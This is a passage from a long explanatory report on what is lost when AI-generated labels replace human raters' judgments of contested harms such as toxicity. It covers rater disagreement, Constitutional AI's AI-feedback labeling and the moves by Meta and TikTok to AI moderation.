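# What is lost when AI labels replace people's ratings of contested harms

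## What a harm label is and how people's ratings become one

A harm label is a recorded judgment on whether a piece of text is harmful in a stated way, such as being toxic or unsafe for a chatbot to send. Online platforms use harm labels to decide which comments to hide or pass to a moderator. AI developers use them to remove abusive text from training data for language models, to teach chatbots which replies to avoid, and to test the result. The labels traditionally came from raters, people who judge items one at a time (many papers call them annotators). Increasingly, AI models judge the items instead.

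Raters often disagree. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, but attentive and informed people also differ over whether a given joke or insult is harmful. In this report, "contested harm" means content of that kind.

The best-known source of automatic harm labels is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Among 223 papers that used the service, it counts 29 that used it to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make people leave a discussion". The definition does not specify which people, and the paper cites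 evidence that the same toxic content repels some readers and engages others. The service closes on December 31, 2026, partly because, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

### One comment through the pipeline

Suppose someone posts this comment under a news story about pensions: "Relax, in ten years the boomers won't be around to vote on it." The site's operator wants to know whether the comment is toxic. One reader takes it as a dry remark about demographics, another hears a joke about old people dying, and a third doesn't see why anyone would ask.

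*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way of settling on a label for each item. Someone fixes the list of permitted labels, collects the items and has raters label them. Aggregation then turns the several ratings of an item into one label, most often by majority vote.

The Civil Comments dataset records the result before that last step. Civil Comments was a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017 and made about 1.8 million comments public. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), each comment had ten raters, though some had more than a hundred, and the recorded value is the fraction who called the comment toxic. If six of ten raters call the boomer comment toxic, its value is 0.6. This is a soft label, which gives a probability or share for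 each category, here 60% toxic and 40% not. Because the shares come from a group of raters, they are also a label distribution.

A hard label is a single category. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) describes the same data as hard labels, with each comment given any label that at least half of its raters chose. The boomer comment, with six votes out of ten, becomes "toxic", as does a comment that all ten raters condemned. A similar comment with four votes becomes "not toxic". The boomer comment therefore gets the same label as the unanimous case, which is four votes away, and a different label from the comment only two votes away.

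Even the soft label doesn't show who objected. The six who did might all be over 65, or they might be a random mix, and the label would be 0.6 either way. Telling the two cases apart requires the separate ratings, stored with some background on each rater.

Ten raters is also more than the norm, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) put at three to five per item in *DICES Dataset*; their own collection has 104 usable ratings for each of 350 chatbot conversations. Small panels can hide a dispute even before their ratings are combined. If 60% of a large population would call the boomer comment toxic, the majority of a random panel of three will rate it "toxic" about 65% of the time and "not toxic" about 35%. In 28% of panels, all three raters will agree, leaving no sign of a dispute in the data. According to *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), disagreement usually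 goes unrecorded because there are too few raters or because the method of combining their answers forces consensus.

In a filter, a model learns from many thousands of labeled comments to score new ones, and the platform hides those that score above a threshold it has chosen. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a Perspective score does not correspond to agreement among raters, though it is easy to mistake for a soft label. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that six in ten readers would object.

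Chatbot developers also ask raters to choose the better of two replies to the same request. A preference model learns to predict these choices, and its scores guide the chatbot's training. If a chatbot offered the boomer line as a joke and six of ten raters preferred a blander reply, a majority vote would record the blander reply as better. The four who preferred the joke would have no effect on what the chatbot learned from that comparison.

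### Measuring agreement

Majority voting is a sensible way to correct for raters misreading or getting tired, because several people together will usually outvote one person's mistake. This reasoning assumes that there is a right answer, and the field's main measure of data quality is built on the same assumption.

The measure is inter-rater agreement. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, describe it as roughly the average probability that two people agree, adjusted for chance. Take two raters and ten comments. Each rater calls five comments toxic, and they give the same answer on eight of the ten, so raw agreement is 0.8. Two people who answered at random, each saying "toxic" half the time, would still agree on about half the comments. The adjusted score is the share of the remaining distance that the raters covered:

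(0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

This version is Cohen's kappa. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, adjusts slightly for sample size and gives 0.62. On both scales, 1 means full agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

If each rater instead calls only one comment toxic, and they pick different ones, they still agree on eight of ten. But two people who each say "not toxic" nine times in ten would agree by chance on 82% of comments (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the score falls to −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Real comment data look more like this second case, since only about 8% of the Civil Comments are labeled toxic. A low score on toxicity can come from the rarity of the category as well as from a dispute over what it means, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

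For a long time, practitioners read a low agreement score as a defect in the data. As Aroyo and Welty describe it, they assumed that if two people gave different answers to the same task, either the task was poorly defined or the raters needed more training. That inference is fair for many tasks. If two people disagree about whether a photograph contains a bird, one of them is probably mistaken.

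The usual response to disagreement among raters was to write longer guidelines. Aroyo and Welty found that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because they forced raters to give answers they did not believe. One set of guidelines for language data told raters to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as placing her in the capital. Raters could all agree on that label even though it was wrong. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labeling, goes further, arguing that high agreement scores require removing divergent raters or labels. That is an overstatement, since people agree about many things without pressure, but it is a fair warning about contested harms, where a very high score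 is a reason to ask how the team got it.

### The perspectivist objection

Perspectivism is the view that raters' disagreement carries information and that dataset builders should keep it. One of its main sources is work on medical text, not toxicity. Aroyo and Welty asked crowd workers what relation a medical sentence stated between two terms. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" for a sentence saying that, with antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used in the Second World War to control the insects that carry typhus. The second sentence is unclear about what antibiotics do to typhus, and the split was evidence of that. So Aroyo and Welty stored the number of votes for each relation instead of choosing one as correct.

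They also asserted that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", but the method requires only that some items allow more than one careful reading.

Basile and colleagues named the position "data perspectivism" in 2021 and divided it into two forms. The weak form collects many ratings but may still reduce them to one label, while the strong form keeps all the ratings throughout the model's training and testing. They argued that the idea applies beyond matters of taste, citing medicine, where agreement on grading ovarian cancer slides had been as low as 0.25.

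Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views involved cannot all be valid. She uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between people who are doing their best, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. One of her examples is "Is this comment toxic?", a question for which it often makes no sense to assume one true answer.

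The strongest numbers are in Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), the conference version of the 2021 paper. In a study of emotion recognition, raters on average agreed with the majority judgment less than half the time, so the official label did not match most of the individual ratings. Agreement was higher in a study where 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 medical images, but none of them matched the majority on more than 89% of cases.

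Both studies show that a majority label represents its raters imperfectly, but they support different conclusions. A patient either has the condition or doesn't, so a radiologist in the minority may simply be wrong. A rating of the boomer comment as harmless can't be checked against a fact of that kind, so the case for keeping it has to rest on more than disagreement among experts.

Perspectivism also costs money because it needs more raters, as Cabitza and colleagues concede. They also concede that standard learning methods expect one label per item and that a model is harder to test without a single correct answer. Lo, Casola and colleagues (2025) respond to the testing problem in *PERSEVAL* by scoring a model on whether it predicts each rater's own label.

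### What dataset builders do in practice

Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages. The table gives their count of datasets for each way the builders handled disagreement. Some datasets used more than one method, so the rows overlap.

| Treatment of disagreement | Datasets (of 135) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 48 |
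| Extra raters brought in to settle it | 27 |
| Discussion meeting | 8 |
| Disputed items discarded | 9 |
| Method not reported | 31 |

Majority voting is the most common method in the survey, used in a little over a third of datasets, though that is a smaller share than some of its critics imply. Most of the alternatives also lose the disagreement between raters. Adding a rater to break a tie still produces a hard label, and discarding disputed items removes the contested cases. Wang and colleagues consider a single label appropriate when the builder wants raters to apply one agreed rule, but counterproductive when the aim is to record the range of opinion.

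Of the 135 datasets, 78 report no rater demographics, and only three mention political leanings. Munir and colleagues argue that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. Outsiders can't check this claim for the 78 datasets, because the published record doesn't say who voted. Hartmann and colleagues also found no documentation of the demographics of the raters behind Perspective.

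### Disagreement can disappear twice

The split over the boomer comment disappears when a majority vote turns the ten ratings into one label. If a model writes the label instead, the split is never recorded, because no people rate the comment. Munir and colleagues find that majority votes silence minority views on toxicity and safety. They also trace a shift from people writing labels, to people checking a model's labels, to labels that no person has written or checked.

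Replacing a majority vote with an AI label changes the data only where the two differ. If a platform that stored the majority answer from panels of three raters switches to a model that returns the same answers, its filter learns from the same data as before. When a panel labeled a comment harmful, the vote had already discarded the rating of anyone who found it harmless. An auditor who compares the AI label with the full spread of human ratings and attributes the whole gap to the model is therefore counting a loss that the vote caused.

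The second loss is still real, and it is harder to undo. After a majority vote, the separate ratings may survive in a file, where someone can recount them by age or politics or apply a different rule. That isn't possible if no one rated the item. Plank maintains a public list of datasets that kept the separate ratings.

Human hard labels also preserve more disagreement than they appear to. If a hundred comments much like the boomer one were each judged by a different panel of three from the same 60/40 population, about 65 would be labeled "toxic" and 35 "not toxic" by majority vote. A filter trained on those labels would learn to give such comments uncertain scores, even though no single label shows any uncertainty. A model that always applied the same reading would give all hundred the same label, and the filter would learn to give them confident scores. So a model can match the most common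 human answer on every comment and still remove uncertainty that the majority votes had left in the data.

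## How AI models came to label harmful content

Before 2022, a developer that wanted its chatbot to avoid harmful replies generally paid people to compare pairs of replies and pick the more harmful one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, did this too. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company then used a language model for those comparisons instead. People still judged which replies were more helpful, but the model made every judgment about harm, following a short list of written principles that Anthropic called a constitution.

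Anthropic wanted to know whether AI could help supervise other AI as systems became too capable for people to check without help. It was also dissatisfied with its human labels. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, so the earlier assistant often avoided controversial questions, and changing the objective meant collecting new labels.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

In the first stage of the method, which involves no labels, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to draw out a harmful response. It then criticizes its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it. Anthropic trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

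The labels come in the second stage. Suppose a user asks for a joke about the pension debate and the new model writes two replies. Reply A is the line about boomers not being around to vote, and reply B makes fun of the length of pension forms. The pair then goes through these steps:

1. A program draws one of 16 principles at random. One of them asks for the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
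2. Another model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, the principle and both replies, set out as a multiple-choice question.
3. The program reads off the probability that the feedback model will answer "A" and the probability that it will answer "B". If these are 0.06 and 0.24, the program rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.2 and 0.8.
4. The pair enters the training data with 0.8 as the target for reply B.
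5. A preference model learns from these targets, and the rest of the training runs as it does with human choices.

Anthropic produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful reply. AI labels therefore made up 57% of the preference data, including all of the harmlessness data. A model also wrote 77% of the prompts used for the harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues called the procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback, after the older reinforcement learning from human feedback.

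The model judged each pair of responses against one randomly drawn principle, so two very similar jokes could get different labels. Anthropic's researchers found that varying the principle made the preference model more robust. Small human panels also label similar comments differently by chance, but this variation comes from 16 wordings that the researchers wrote, and it need not match any division among readers. They called their choice of wordings ad hoc and wrote that a larger set of stakeholders should redo them. Later projects asked members of the public to help write such principles.

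Crowdworkers compared the finished chatbots and judged those trained on AI labels less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human labels. The test was not quite even, because the graders were told to prefer a reply that explained its objection over one that dodged the question. The human labels were collected earlier, when workers had no such instruction and tended to reward dodging. Some of the advantage probably came from the AI labels following newer instructions.

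### What the model's probability means

The 0.8 for reply B is a soft label that expresses the feedback model's confidence in that answer under the principle it received, not the share of people who prefer it. The model could give 0.8 to a reply that nearly everyone prefers or to one that only about half of readers prefer.

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. A hard label records probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 both as 1, so the preference model is trained to treat the two choices as equally clear. The researchers suspected that soft labels did better because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. Anthropic's researchers had written the test comparisons and ranked the replies themselves, so "right" here means matching their rankings. Good calibration against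 those rankings doesn't show how a population would divide over a joke, which would require asking many people to compare the same pair of replies.

The researchers also had the feedback model reason step by step in writing before it answered. This made larger models more accurate on the test comparisons, but it pushed the probabilities near 0 or 1, even when the choice was close. The written reasoning usually stated which option was better, and once the text says that B is less harmful, the model is almost certain to answer "B". Another run of the reasoning might end with A, so averaging several runs would give a graded figure again. The researchers did average five runs in one test of accuracy.

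For the training data, the researchers used a simpler fix called clamping, which raised any probability below 0.4 to 0.4 and lowered any above 0.6 to 0.6. Without clamping, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting probabilities to between 0.2 and 0.8 had helped slightly, and the narrower range helped more. Clamping preserves which reply the model chose but discards nearly all information about how strongly it favored that reply. A near tie between two jokes and an easy choice between a threat and an apology both become 0.6 if the model's reasoning ends in a firm verdict each time.

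Someone who opens a dataset and finds the value 0.6 therefore needs to know how it got there.

| Where the 0.6 comes from | What it means |
|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Six in ten raters called the comment toxic |
| Perspective API | A scaled toxicity score, not a share of raters |
| Feedback model answering directly | The model gives the option a 60% probability |
| Feedback model answering after reasoning, clamped to 40–60% | The model chose this option, usually with a probability near 1 before clamping |

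### Written policies in current practice

Anthropic still uses a constitution in training, though a very different one. *Claude's new constitution*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, reports that Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses", which can help train future versions of Claude. This is self-labeling, in which a developer uses its own model's judgments to train its next model or a filter. Unlike the 2022 paper, the 2026 announcement doesn't give the number of comparisons that came from AI and from people.

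*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaces an earlier list of standalone principles with long explanations of what Anthropic wants and why. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules make behavior easier to predict and violations easier to identify, while judgment adapts better to new situations but is harder to evaluate. They generally favor judgment, keep firm rules for a few high-stakes matters, and write that by good values they don't mean a fixed set of "correct" ones. This leaves the model more room to interpret the boomer joke than a flat rule against jokes about people dying would.

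OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two downloadable models that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and label the content. Mozilla.ai's documentation for the models describes a setup in which each reply ends with either VIOLATION or SAFE. If a site's policy forbade jokes about the death of any group, the models would probably label the boomer comment a violation. If the operator then rewrote the policy to cover only threats, the label would probably change to safe, with no new raters and no retraining.

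The gpt-oss-safeguard models grew out of an internal OpenAI tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it on policy-labeling tasks and rewarded consistent judgments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Consistency is desirable when the policy settles a case, but in other cases a consistent label can hide the fact that careful readers of the policy would disagree.

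Human labels are still useful, judging by the results so far. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model reached 46.3% accuracy on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. OpenAI found that ordinary classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends models that reason from a policy to developers who lack those examples, or who care more about explainable labels than about speed.

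### The practical case for AI labels

Money is an obvious reason to switch. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report otherwise critical of automated moderation, grants that human review is costly and difficult to scale. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarizes a Financial Times report that Meta's move to language models should save it billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that saving money is the goal. A classifier that reads the policy also lets a platform change a rule and apply it within hours, whereas a dataset of human labels still reflects the old instructions until someone pays to replace it, as happened with Anthropic's evasive assistant.

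Critics of AI labeling tend to underrate the argument from consistency. Thousands of moderators will read the same rule in different ways. If one removes your joke while another leaves up your neighbor's identical joke, you have a fair complaint, whichever moderator was right. Recording their disagreement in a dataset doesn't help you. A platform has to do something with each post, and it's reasonable to ask it to treat like posts alike.

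Bai and colleagues also argued that written principles are easier to inspect than human labels. Developers often keep their labels private, and even when they publish them, nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and work out their combined effect. Anyone can read a list of 16 principles and object to one. This is an improvement, but to know what "less harmful" means in practice, you still have to see how the model applies it to particular jokes. Bai and colleagues warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

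Moderation can also harm the people who do it. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), Lynda Ouazar, who moderated videos at TikTok for three years, describes seeing terrorism, rape, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and animal abuse. Former moderators in Kenya have taken legal action against Meta over severe mental health problems after reviewing graphic content for as little as $1.50 an hour. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the writer Charles Arthur as saying that the public disapproves when human moderators are traumatized, but also complains about jobs and accountability when AI replaces them.

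This is a strong argument for automating the review of graphic material, which attentive people rarely disagree about, but a weaker one for content like the boomer comment. Reading insults all day is unpleasant and can also do harm, but a platform could use a model to review the worst videos and still pay people to rate disputed jokes.

### Meta and TikTok cut human moderation

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used AI against spam and abuse for years while also paying moderators at companies such as Accenture. In March 2026 it decided to rely less on those companies and more on tools built on language models (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The Decoder reports that Meta wants AI to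 handle more than 90% of review requests for some types of content by the end of the year. It adds that Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers, so the models' judgments still derive from people's, but there are fewer new human decisions to train on as the reviewers leave.

*Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta's 2026 announcement, reports that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. People will keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. The published results all concern fraud, impersonation, stolen accounts and solicitation, where the facts usually settle whether someone broke the rule, and none concern insults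 or jokes.

TikTok has gone further toward automation, at least by its own count. Elton reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection, and that in August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. The remaining removals could still number more than five million in three months. The 97% also covers only removals, so it leaves out videos that a person reviewed and kept up, which may include a good share of contested content.

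Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) summarizes complaints that several unnamed Meta employees made to the Guardian in November 2026 about the switch to AI moderation. They said layoffs had left "skeleton teams", some cut by half or two-thirds. The AI systems, they said, struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said it had become harder to get errors corrected, even for people who knew someone at the company.

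The monitoring group Repro Uncensored counted 210 incidents of account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Bot Mutiny points out that the group's report doesn't establish how many of the 657 incidents involved AI moderation. Meta attributes most of the takedowns in Brazil to court orders and electoral rules.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had welcomed the March plan with reservations. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, saw benefits in scale and in sparing reviewers, but worried about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay". On October 1 the Board opened a consultation, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), which will draw on confidential early access to Meta's system. The Board asks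 for comments on bias, less widely used languages, appeals, auditing and when to pass a case to a person, but doesn't directly ask what a platform should do when careful reviewers disagree.

CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, replied with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The paper describes a video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, captioned "6 million" and a juice-box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model or human moderator that misses this code has made an ordinary error. Anyone who understands the caption can see what is wrong with it without a panel of raters.

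### What counts as a mistake

In response to its employees, Meta said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when acting against content that breaks its rules, and found 10% more actual violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes the statement in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Meta hasn't published the data behind these figures.

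Both sides could be right. If the 13% is a drop in the rate of mistakes, a system that makes 15% more decisions than people did will make about as many mistakes as they did, and a system that makes even more decisions will make more mistakes. One employee complained that faster systems make mistakes at greater scale. The mistakes may also be more alike, because a single model can mislabel the same joke every time someone posts it, while a thousand moderators would mislabel different jokes.

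An overall error rate can also hide poor performance on contested cases. Suppose human reviewers make 900 decisions about scams and 100 about jokes, and get 72 of the scams and 28 of the jokes wrong. A model that got 47 of the same scams and 40 of the same jokes wrong would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but do much worse on jokes. Performance seems to vary by subject in practice too. According to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Meta claimed in 2025 only that language models were beginning to beat humans in "select policy areas".

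To count mistakes, Meta needs a correct answer for each post, and it takes that answer from its own rules, which change. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* describes how Meta lifted restrictions in January 2025 on some speech it had previously treated as harmful, including some criticisms of immigrants, women and transgender people. Removing such a post was enforcing the policy in December 2024 but a mistake a few months later, even though the post was no less hurtful to the people it was about.

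The 13% figure is still meaningful, because a company is entitled to rules and users are better off if it applies them accurately. But the figure measures how closely a reviewer follows Meta's policy. Suppose the policy allows the boomer comment. The six in ten raters who found it toxic would count as mistaken if they acted on that judgment as moderators, and a model that always allowed the comment would count as correct every time.

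The Oversight Board's co-chairs asked Meta in March to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. A breakdown by type of content would be just as useful, because it would show whether the improvement extends beyond scams. Someone would still have to ask a range of Meta's users to find out how many of the "correct" removals were posts those users would have disagreed about.

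## Deciding whose judgment a label should record

A post can be allowed under a platform's rules and still offend most of the people who see it. Anyone who builds a dataset of such posts has to decide which of these facts the label should record. That decision affects whom to recruit, what to ask them and whether to treat their disagreement as error. It also affects how much the builder loses by having a model do the rating.

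### Prescriptive and descriptive labeling

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of asking for a label. Prescriptive labeling asks raters to apply a rule whether or not they agree with it, while descriptive labeling asks for their own view. For the boomer comment, a prescriptive question might be "Does this break our rule against wishing death on a group?" and a descriptive one "Do you personally find this toxic?" The same rater could reasonably answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

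To show how much the request matters, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table shows how much the raters in each group agreed. Fleiss' kappa adjusts for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, but works for more than two raters.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
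|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Raters were assigned at random, so those with detailed guidelines probably held views as varied as everyone else's. They set those views aside to follow the guidelines, as a platform enforcing a policy would want. The 0.78 is therefore not evidence that people agree about hate speech.

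The short definition had no measurable effect. Raters who received it seem to have relied on their own opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts as the raters who were asked for their feelings. A model given a one-line definition also has to decide what the definition leaves open, though its consistent labels can make this hard to see.

Each kind of labeling has drawbacks. Prescriptive guidelines take expertise to write and never cover everything, even at 300 pages, the length of Facebook's when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. But when raters disagree, the builder learns that either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work. Descriptive labeling needs many more raters. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views on an item takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds, and they cite a study by Sap and colleagues that used 641 raters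 but covered only 15 posts. Descriptive labeling also makes it harder to tell a sincere minority view from a mistake.

Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they object to dataset builders not choosing one. They think most had not chosen. The resulting labels are neither a survey of opinion nor an application of a policy.

Small changes in the question can also change the labels. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Balagopalan and colleagues asked some raters whether an outfit matched a description and others whether it broke a dress code based on that description. Raters were less willing to report a violation than to report the facts that constituted it, perhaps because they were thinking of the penalty. A platform that plans to use labels to remove posts should therefore ask raters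 about removal, or at least tell them how it will use their labels.

### Three roles for a rater

When raters and the people who hired them disagree about a comment, whether the raters' answer should prevail depends on why they were asked. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play in training a chatbot, and the distinction applies equally well to moderation data.

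In the role Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every item. The designers may overrule them freely, since the labels are meant to reproduce the designers' judgment. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

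An AI label leaves most of this intact, as long as the designers check the model against items they have labeled themselves. They might still miss the chat room, because a rater who asks whether a joke about old people dying counts as a threat reveals a gap in the rule that stays hidden when a model simply returns a label.

Raters can also give designers evidence they don't already have. It may be about a fact, such as whether a phrase is a coded insult, or about a community's views, such as whether its members would find the phrase offensive. Designers who disregard good evidence are making a mistake, even if they own the system.

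When raters are reporting a fact, an accurate model can replace one of them. But a thousand labels from one model are weaker evidence than reports from a thousand people. The usual argument for trusting a majority, Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes that voters are right more often than not and make independent errors, and one model is likely to make similar errors on similar comments. When the evidence concerns a community's views, an AI label predicts what a survey would find. A hard label, which gives a single answer, discards the share of people holding each view, which the survey was meant to measure. A soft label estimates those shares, but it is useful only if someone has checked it against real people's answers.

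In the third role, authority, the raters' answer counts because of who they are, and it can settle a dispute without being correct in any further sense. Coyne compares such a panel to a "mini-legislature" and sets two conditions. The panel must be a random or representative selection of the public, and the designers must have agreed to give it a say; a lone crowdworker meets neither condition.

When an AI label replaces people's ratings, those people lose all authority over the judgment, however accurate the label is. Likewise, a perfect forecast of an election would not entitle the forecaster to appoint the winner. People can still have authority at an earlier step. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variation on Anthropic's method, a group chosen to represent the public selects the principles and a model only applies them.

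The table sets out what each role requires, with evidence divided by what it is about. The sample questions are Coyne's.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Designers' own labels; inter-rater agreement | One category is usually enough |
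| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | "Is this harmful given what you know?" | Inter-rater agreement | One category is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would the community find this offensive?" | Neither agreement nor designers' labels | Keep the shares |
| Authority | A random, representative panel | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither agreement nor designers' labels | By whatever rule is fair; majority rule is a common default |

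If a company drops raters who disagree with its staff and then presents the rest as the voice of the public, it has removed the independence that would have given those raters authority. Coyne warns that such a company can appear to share responsibility for its decisions while keeping control of them.

Coyne's roles also show that Anthropic's 2022 switch changed whose judgment the labels recorded, as well as replacing the people who gave them. In its earlier work with human labels, the company let crowdworkers interpret "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as evidence. Under the constitution, Anthropic's researchers chose the principles, which is extension, and the model interpreted the words based on its training text. A test of whether the new labels are more accurate than the old ones assumes that both were meant to measure the same thing.

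When choosing the raters' role, it helps to ask who or what could show a label to be wrong. If the policy's author could, the raters are extending the author's judgment. If an expert or a survey could, the raters are giving evidence. Sometimes reasonable people would still disagree after hearing from all of these. Coyne sees two options in that case. The designers can decide because the system is theirs, or a representative group can decide because the system affects everyone. Ownership is a good enough reason for designers to decide matters of style, such as how cheerful a chatbot should sound. Letting them decide also keeps responsibility clearly with the company. Coyne favors representative panels for decisions that greatly affect the public.

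### Disagreement and value pluralism

People who want to preserve disagreement often appeal to value pluralism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines it as the view that there are several moral values, which cannot be reduced to each other or to one "supervalue". Monists hold that there is only one ultimate value, such as well-being. Whether pluralism is true and whether people disagree are separate questions.

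Two monists who care only about well-being can disagree about the boomer comment because one expects it to upset pensioners and the other thinks nobody will mind. A single rater can also value both humor and respect for the old, decide that the joke should be removed, and still regret losing it. Philosophers including Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker took such regret as a sign that values are plural, since if only one value mattered, it would be odd to regret choosing more of it over less. Ten such raters might all vote "toxic", and their unanimous label would not record the conflict between humor and respect.

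A split among raters is only weak evidence that they hold different values until someone has ruled out other explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists several, including different factual beliefs, self-interest, prejudice and too little reflection. It calls a disagreement "radical" if the disagreement would persist without any of these.

One proposed example of radical disagreement is over how harshly people may respond to insults. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett traced some of the violence among white men in the American South to a culture of honor that permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Doris and colleagues argue that no factual mistake explains the difference between Southern and Northern attitudes, so it might well persist under ideal conditions. Others reply that more systematic reflection might resolve it. Philosophers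 haven't settled how much moral disagreement is radical, and counting votes on toxic comments won't answer that question.

A dataset builder doesn't need to wait for them. Value pluralism doesn't imply relativism, the idea that all value systems are equally true. You can also defend tolerance of different value systems without believing in plural values. Someone who is sure the boomer joke has one right answer can still want the record to show that readers disagreed.

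If value pluralism is true, it creates a problem that soft labels don't solve. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies this to moderation, where no weighting of freedom of expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy resolves every conflict among them without sacrificing something important. A soft label of 0.6 records the share of raters who decided against the joke, but not what any of them thought they were giving up. To learn that, the builder would have to collect their reasons.

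### What a pluralistic system would do

Pluralistic alignment means building AI systems to serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the boomer comment is offensive.

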